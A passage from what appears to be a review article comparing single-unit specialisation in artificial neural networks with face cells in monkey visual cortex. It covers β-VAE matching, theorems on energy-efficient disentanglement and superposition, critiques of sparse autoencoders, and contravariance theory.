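The penalty encourages the latent units to vary independently, and a larger β strengthens this effect. After training on the faces shown to the monkeys, many units each controlled one recognisable property. Changing a single unit's output altered the hairstyle, apparent age or smile of the rebuilt face.

Some neurons' responses varied with the same properties. One was sensitive to the thickness of the hair, and another responded differently when the face was smiling. To measure how far a neuron corresponded to just one unit, the team divided its highest correlation with any unit by the sum of its correlations with all of them. If a neuron's correlations with four units are 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If all four were equal, it would be 0.25.

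The β-VAE had a higher average ratio than any of the rival models, which included a large network trained to recognise faces and a hand-built description of face shape and appearance like the one Chang and Tsao used. A second measure, of how well a single unit accounts for a neuron's variation, gave the same result. By that measure, the β-VAE did about as well as a small sample of the neurons. Versions of the network whose units were better separated also matched the neurons better.

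The most important control replaced the recorded responses with weighted mixtures of those responses. This made the match significantly worse, so the network's units corresponded better to the actual neurons than to mixtures of them, which linear prediction could not have shown.

The team also rebuilt faces from very few neurons. They matched each of 12 latent units with the neuron most like it, estimated the unit's output from that neuron alone, and fed the estimates into the half of the network that rebuilds pictures. The network produced recognisable versions of faces it had not been trained on. The nearest rival models needed twice as many neurons and produced poorer pictures.

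These results seem to conflict with Chang and Tsao's finding that the average face cell is tuned to about six of 50 dimensions. Both can be true, because the number of features a cell is tuned to depends on how one describes the face. A cell that follows one direction in face space is tuned to a single feature if the description includes that direction, and to several if it doesn't. The β-VAE may have learned directions closer to the ones the cells follow.

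The ratio does not measure how strong a match is. A neuron with correlations of 0.04, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 also scores 0.67, although the network predicts almost none of its activity. The names of the units are uncertain too. If most of the people with long hair in the photographs are women, a unit or neuron that follows hair length will also seem to follow gender.

The comparison's greatest limitation is that the monkeys and the network were shown only faces. It can't show whether a neuron that tracks the smile unit's response to faces would also track its response to a clock, or whether a β-VAE trained on all kinds of objects would have units that match IT cells. Higgins and colleagues hope the method will extend to other objects, but portraits are an unusually easy case because they share a layout and differ in fairly few ways. The team also used average firing rates, and Shi's later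 recordings showed that a face cell's tuning changes within one response, so an average may combine two codes, and a single latent unit can match only their sum.

### Models that fit equally well but behave differently

A network can also match the brain on ordinary photographs and fail on pictures designed to test it. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) tested leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used each model to create images intended to make neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire at chosen levels, then recorded from the neurons while the monkey viewed the images. Some models controlled the firing better than others.

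This is a harder test than prediction because a model that has learned the wrong feature will exaggerate that feature in the pictures it generates. In the earlier example, a model that relied on colour would perfectly predict a shape cell's responses to red balls and grey bricks. But when used to generate a picture to excite the cell even more, it would produce something redder, and the cell would not respond to the change.

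Category selectivity doesn't match exactly either. Dipani and Murty, in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, report that networks have units selective for faces, scenes, bodies and words, but that their selectivity differs from that of human brain areas in consistent ways. In Shi's check on AlexNet, face-selective units, unlike face cells, had similar axes for faces and for objects.

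### How similar is one brain to another?

No two brains are identical, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a network match a monkey's neurons better than another monkey's neurons do. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the difference between individuals as the standard. Researchers choose a measure and calculate two sets of distances:

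- the distance between each pair of animals (or people)
- the distance between the model and each animal

A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model meant to represent the whole animal, not just one brain area, must also reproduce the animals' behaviour.

Some existing models look much better by this standard. If two monkeys' responses had a similarity of 0.6, a model that reached 0.54 would seem far from perfect but would have 90 per cent of the similarity between the two monkeys. Feather and colleagues report roughly this percentage for widely used recordings from monkey IT cortex, and conclude that the field needs harder tests. In part of the monkey's frontal cortex, the best models fall far short of the standard.

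With few animals, however, a model can pass too easily. Three monkeys give three distances between animals and three between the model and each animal. Even if every model distance were larger than every animal distance, a standard rank test would give a p-value of 2/20 = 0.1, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Many recording studies use only two monkeys, so the result would have to depend on the comparison of averages.

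The result also depends on how the match is measured. The 90 per cent score for IT cortex comes from linear prediction, which would give the same score if all the network's units were replaced with random mixtures of them. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest measure that suits the question, which for single units means some form of one-to-one matching.

Even then, the comparison could favour the network. In many experiments, an electrode array records at most a few hundred cells, so the best match for one monkey's cell may be among the millions of unrecorded cells in the other monkey. In a network, researchers can search every unit. If each cell is matched to its best partner, a network with thousands of units could score higher than the second monkey just because it has more candidates. A fair test would use as many network units as recorded neurons, or a measure like soft matching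 that also accounts for unmatched units.

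## Mathematical accounts of when a single unit should specialise

Single units in separately trained networks resemble each other more than chance would predict, and so, to a lesser extent, do network units and neurons in the brain. Measurements alone can't explain this resemblance or show whether each unit should respond to only one thing. Several theorists have tried to derive the answers from what a network has to compute and the resources its activity uses.

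### Why a linear layer has no special units

Take two layers with no nonlinear function between them. The first multiplies an input x by a table of weights A, and the second multiplies the result by B. If Q is any rotation, then

(BQᵀ)(QA)x = BAx

because Qᵀ undoes Q. As with the readouts described earlier, the rotation changes every unit's responses but not the final result, so performance can't favour one version over another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make this point about the residual stream of a Transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

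A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately breaks the symmetry. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative values into zero. If two units have inputs of 1 and −1, their outputs are 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first, as with the "face" and "red" units earlier, changes the inputs to 0 and −1.41, so both outputs are 0. The next layer then receives the same values as it would if both inputs were zero. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network can compute, so training can favour some axes over others, though the favoured axes don't necessarily each have a single meaning.

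Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the favoured axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 networks of two designs to classify small photographs into ten categories. They also trained half the networks to match one layer of a reference network as closely as possible, as measured by the soft matching score, and the other half to differ from it. The networks trained to match were significantly more accurate, whichever layer the team chose, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

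This fits the idea that some axes work better than others, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the axes, because the soft matching score also depends on what information a layer carries. A network penalised for resembling the reference may have lost useful features, and a network rewarded for it may have copied features the reference had already learned. Penalising the difference between a layer's score and its score after rotation would be a cleaner test.

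### When one factor per unit saves energy

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, worked out conditions under which the best axes each have a single meaning. They started from the facts that a neuron's firing rate can't be negative and that firing uses energy.

Their first theorem concerns independent factors e₁ to eₖ, such as an object's size and colour, each of which varies equally far above and below zero. Every unit outputs a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline, which must be large enough to keep the output non-negative. Energy use is the average squared output, summed over the units. Of all such codes with the same total variance, the ones that use the least energy are those in which no unit responds to more than one factor.

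Suppose there are two factors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Code | Outputs of the two units | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per unit | e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1 | 2.67 |
| Mixed | (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + 1.41 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + 1.41 | 4.67 |

Both codes carry the same information. But in a mixed unit, both factors can pull the output down at once, so the unit needs a higher baseline, and that baseline costs energy all the time. In general,

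energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

Here a is the largest value a factor can take, σ² is the factor's variance, C is the total variance of the units, and Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in unit j. The last term is zero only if every unit has at most one nonzero weight.

A second theorem, which needs more conditions, covers a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and must separate them. The mixing must keep the factors at right angles and equally strong, the next layer must be able to reconstruct the input perfectly using weights of a fixed total size, and each unit's output must still be a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant.

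The published version left out this last condition, and the team has since corrected the omission. The correction matters because real networks don't have to use such linear codes. One unit can output the positive part of a quantity and another the negative part, so neither needs a baseline. In the corrected paper's example, four units carry two mixed quantities this way, using half the energy of the best linear code. Applying the same method to the two unmixed factors also halves the energy, so in this case saving energy gives no reason to specialise.

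For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from simulations. Networks separated the factors when they combined non-negative outputs with penalties on activity and on large weights. In simple linear networks, removing any one of these three constraints made units mix the factors again. When the input was a nonlinear function of the factors, units in the early layers stayed mixed and only the later layers separated the factors.

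### Which combinations occur

Few properties of the world are independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that units can specialise even when the factors they represent are not independent. Specialisation depends mainly on whether the factors can take their extreme values in every combination.

Suppose a unit could respond to the sum of two uncorrelated factors, each with a lowest value of −1, and each unit's baseline is penalised by its square. If both factors can be at their lowest together, the mixed unit needs a baseline of 2, which gives a penalty of 2² = 4. Two separate units would each need a baseline of 1, which gives a lower total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, so separating the factors is better. If the factors are never at their lowest together and their sum never falls below −1.2, the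 mixed unit needs a baseline of only 1.2. Its penalty is then 1.44, which is lower than that of two separate units.

In one of the team's examples, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. The team also trained small nonlinear networks to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in the region it was. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers made units much more mixed than making the answers equally dependent in other ways.

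The theory also accounts for why two experiments on grid cells gave different results. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Their firing patterns shifted towards rewards in the first experiment but encoded only location in the second. In the first, the rewards stayed in the same places all day, so some combinations of location and reward never occurred. In the second, the animals also spent time looking for randomly placed rewards, so every combination was possible, though some were much more common than others.

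Applied to pictures, this reasoning suggests that "face" and "red" should have separate units, because pictures commonly contain both, either one alone, or neither. Eyes and mouths seldom appear without each other, so a single unit might well respond to both.

Dorrell and colleagues also simulated a network that tracked three objects, with a separate set of units for each. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the third object's units would have seemed to mix those two, because its position was correlated with theirs. They warn that some neurons with mixed selectivity may similarly be specialists in something that nobody measured.

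### Costs that brains have and networks lack

These theorems give more reason to expect specialisation in neurons than in artificial units. Like neurons, ReLU units can't have negative outputs, and many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is roughly comparable to a brain's need to limit the resources it uses to maintain connections. But every spike uses energy, whereas machine-learning researchers less often penalise activity, as Whittington and colleagues note. Ordinary networks also have no wiring to keep short, unlike brains and topographic networks.

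The theorems also simplify the brain by treating a neuron's output as a smooth, noiseless rate rather than a series of spikes. Dorrell and colleagues list noise, anatomical constraints and sparse connections among the effects still to be studied.

Both theories also assume that there are at least as many units as factors. With fewer units, the conclusion can reverse.

### More features than units

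In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. This works because most features are absent most of the time.

Suppose one unit has to represent two features, x₁ and x₂, each either present (1) or absent (0). The unit can output h = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer can decode a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This is exact unless both features are present, when h is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both, a total squared error of 2. Alternatively, the unit can represent x₁ alone, and the network can always output the average value of x₂. If each feature is present with probability p, the average errors are as follows.

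| p | Sharing the unit: 2p² | Dropping one feature: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below one third, and for rare features it is far better.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists of such features, some more important than others. In one experiment, five ReLU units had to represent ten features. For each level of sparsity, the team trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the smallest error.

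| How often each feature was present | What the five units carried |
|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | Five features, one per unit |
| 20 to 50% | Three features with their own units, and three sharing two units |
| 15% | Two with their own units, and five sharing three |
| 12% | One with its own unit, and six sharing four |
| 5 to 8% | Eight sharing all five |
| 4% or less | Ten, each represented by a pair of units |

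Five units can form ten pairs, so in the last case each unit helps represent four features. The same network design produces specialised units, mixed units or both, depending only on how rare the features are.

*Toy Models of Superposition* notes that its toy model gains nothing from its ReLU units, which only restrict how it can store features, and that it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The paper has led to more rigorous work, including *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), which aims to prove how much superposition helps in the simplest version of the model. But a unit with several meanings does not prove superposition, because a network with random weights may have such units too, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes.

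Whether a layer should specialise therefore depends on the number of useful features per unit, and nobody knows how to count features. Elhage and colleagues mostly took a feature to be a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is especially unhelpful here because it assumes that units would specialise if there were enough of them.

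### Looking for the hidden features

If features share units, they should lie along directions that don't line up with single units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such directions in an image classifier. They grouped pictures that produced similar activity in a layer of 256 units and took the direction of each group. They scored each direction and each unit by the similarity of the five pictures that activated it most. The directions scored higher than the units, and the results were largely the same for three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain.

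Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition. The evidence is fairly weak, because directions can be easier to interpret than units even when there are no more features than units, for example when the features are simply rotated relative to the units. The method may also favour directions, since pictures that produce similar activity tend to look alike.

Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used attempt to recover all the features at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activity **x** of one layer. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of directions,

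**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

where the number of directions m is often 16 to 64 times the number of units, and most of the amounts zⱼ are zero for any one input. In the standard version, training reduces

loss = |**x** − rebuilt **x**|² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The second term keeps the amounts sparse, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature the network uses. Early versions of the method found directions for DNA sequences and legal terms, among other things, in small language models. By 2024, researchers had applied the method to large commercial models.

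Since then, several tests have given poor results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model, Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 features. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activity, not a list of what the model truly uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict text. The unstable features matter little individually, but together they reflect a recurring structure that each autoencoder divides differently, so the rotation problem reappears within part of the activity space.

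Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. Yet all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features.

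The team also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random. These scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), matching known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The comparison is weaker evidence for one of the baselines, which let each direction move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can still have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to its starting direction, so it could have learned a good deal. Even so, high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

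### Sparse autoencoders and brain data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of six image networks and paired each voxel in brain scans of eight people with the most similar autoencoder unit. Units paired with voxels in the areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded to pictures of those things.

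The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average over voxels was only 0.24, even when each voxel's match could come from any of the six networks. An average of 0.24 is equivalent to about 6 per cent of the variation in a voxel's response. The team also used each unit's value before the step that sets negative values to zero. Without that step, the units are weighted sums of the layer's activity and are not sparse, so the result doesn't show that voxels respond to sparse features.

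Superposition could also explain why one-to-one matching between networks gives such modest scores. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, point out that two networks can represent the same features but combine them differently in their units. If one network has a separate unit for each feature and a unit in the other mixes three features equally, the mixed unit's best correlation with any unit in the first network is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

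They trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features and found that nearly every unit combined the shared features differently from its best match in the other network. Matching sparse autoencoder features instead of units sharply raised the matching score for networks with 16 or 32 units, but lowered it for networks with eight, perhaps because each pair of those networks had few features in common. They found similar gains in the deep layers of image classifiers. Linear regression also predicted human brain scans better from autoencoder features than from the original units, but this method can't show that single features match single neurons.

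### When a hard task forces units to agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that a hard task has few efficient solutions, so networks that solve it must be alike, even in their single units.

A layer in network A can be weakly or strongly aligned with a layer in network B. The layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the inputs to A's units into the inputs to B's units. They are strongly aligned if each axis in A corresponds to one axis in B, apart from a change of scale. A rotation preserves weak alignment but usually destroys strong alignment.

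The first theorem shows that weak alignment at two successive layers can force strong alignment at the earlier one. A ReLU unit's output bends where its input passes zero. Suppose two units in A have inputs p and q. The next layer's activity then bends at the pictures for which p = 0 or q = 0. If the corresponding units in B have inputs p + q and p − q, the activity of B's next layer bends at different pictures. No linear map can remove a bend or move it to another picture, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer unless their units in the earlier layer line up.

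This works only for used axes. A ReLU unit's axis is used if the unit's input is negative for some of the task's data and positive for the rest, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. The input must change sign because a unit that is always on has no kink within the data, and one that is always off contributes nothing.

Let m(ε) be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of this design can solve the task with an error of at most ε. Let d be the number of units in A's layer. If A solves the task that well, it must have at least m(ε) used axes, and each of them has a partner in B, so

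share of aligned axes ≥ m(ε) / d

If the task needs at least 80 used axes, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 80 per cent of the axes in a layer of 100 units, but for only 8 per cent in a layer of 1,000.

When the linear agreement is imperfect, the guarantee falls by (mismatch / κ)² / d, where the mismatch combines the errors at both layers and κ depends on the set of networks and on how exactly the axes have to match. With m = 80 and d = 100, a mismatch of 5κ lowers the guarantee from 80 to 55 per cent, and a mismatch of 9κ removes it.

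A second theorem explains why the layers should be weakly aligned to begin with. In minimal networks, which have no redundant units, agreement at the last layer almost always forces agreement at the layer before, and so on back through the network. The team calls this "zippering". (They credit ChatGPT with several of the key ideas.) Here too, imperfect agreement weakens the result:

share of axes aligned to accuracy θ ≥ 1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d)

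where e is the mismatch at the last layer and L is the product of the factors by which the error can grow at each step back. With e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and d = 100, the guarantee is 99 per cent if the error never grows. If it can double at each of five steps, L is 32 and the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these constants for real networks.

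### Do real networks and brains meet the conditions?

There is some evidence that different networks meet the condition of near-linear agreement. Imran Thobani and colleagues found in 2025 that separately trained networks similar to AlexNet were close to linear agreement before each nonlinear step and much further from it afterwards, as the theory predicts if the units are used. Agreement between networks and brains is harder to judge because the theorem compares the inputs to units before the nonlinear step, whereas electrodes usually record spikes, which are a neuron's output.

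Nobody has measured m(ε) for a realistic task. Doing so would require training networks with narrower layers, or removing units, until the task became impossible. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high, partly because performance keeps improving as language models get larger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. However, most of the units in Parde's face-recognition network could be removed with little effect on identification. This suggests that m can be far below d, although the experiment tested what information remained, not how many nonlinear units the task needs.

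Minimality is perhaps the least realistic condition for a brain, because many cells in a face patch have similar preferences. The theorems can treat exact copies as a single axis, but real neurons are more often similar than identical. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy, and present this as a hypothesis to test.

The layers also have to correspond. The theory allows for networks of different depths, but IT cortex has no single preceding layer because it receives several inputs and feedback. The two systems must also solve the same task, but a network trained to name objects does only part of what a monkey's visual system does.

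Transformers are a partial exception to the theorem. According to Yamins and Nayebi, it holds for the units inside a Transformer's layers but not for the residual stream, so it can't explain the specialised units that Robinson found at the layer outputs of some vision Transformers.

### Shared axes without names

Superposition makes linear agreement less likely. A layer that stores 64 features in 32 units can keep only 32 combinations of them. If two networks keep different combinations, no linear map turns one set into the other. Longon and colleagues found mismatched units in their toy networks, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because those networks probably didn't meet its conditions.

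But superposition doesn't rule out shared axes. If two networks both learned the code with ten features in five units, and paired the features in the same way, their units would match exactly and still be mixed, like the units u and v earlier. An axis might also follow a single property that people have no word for, such as a particular combination of curvature and texture.

A harder task can increase or reduce specialisation. If it requires more features, it may use more of a layer's units, which raises m/d and forces more axes to align. But if the extra features are rare and outnumber the units, each unit may also have to represent more features, which works against specialisation.
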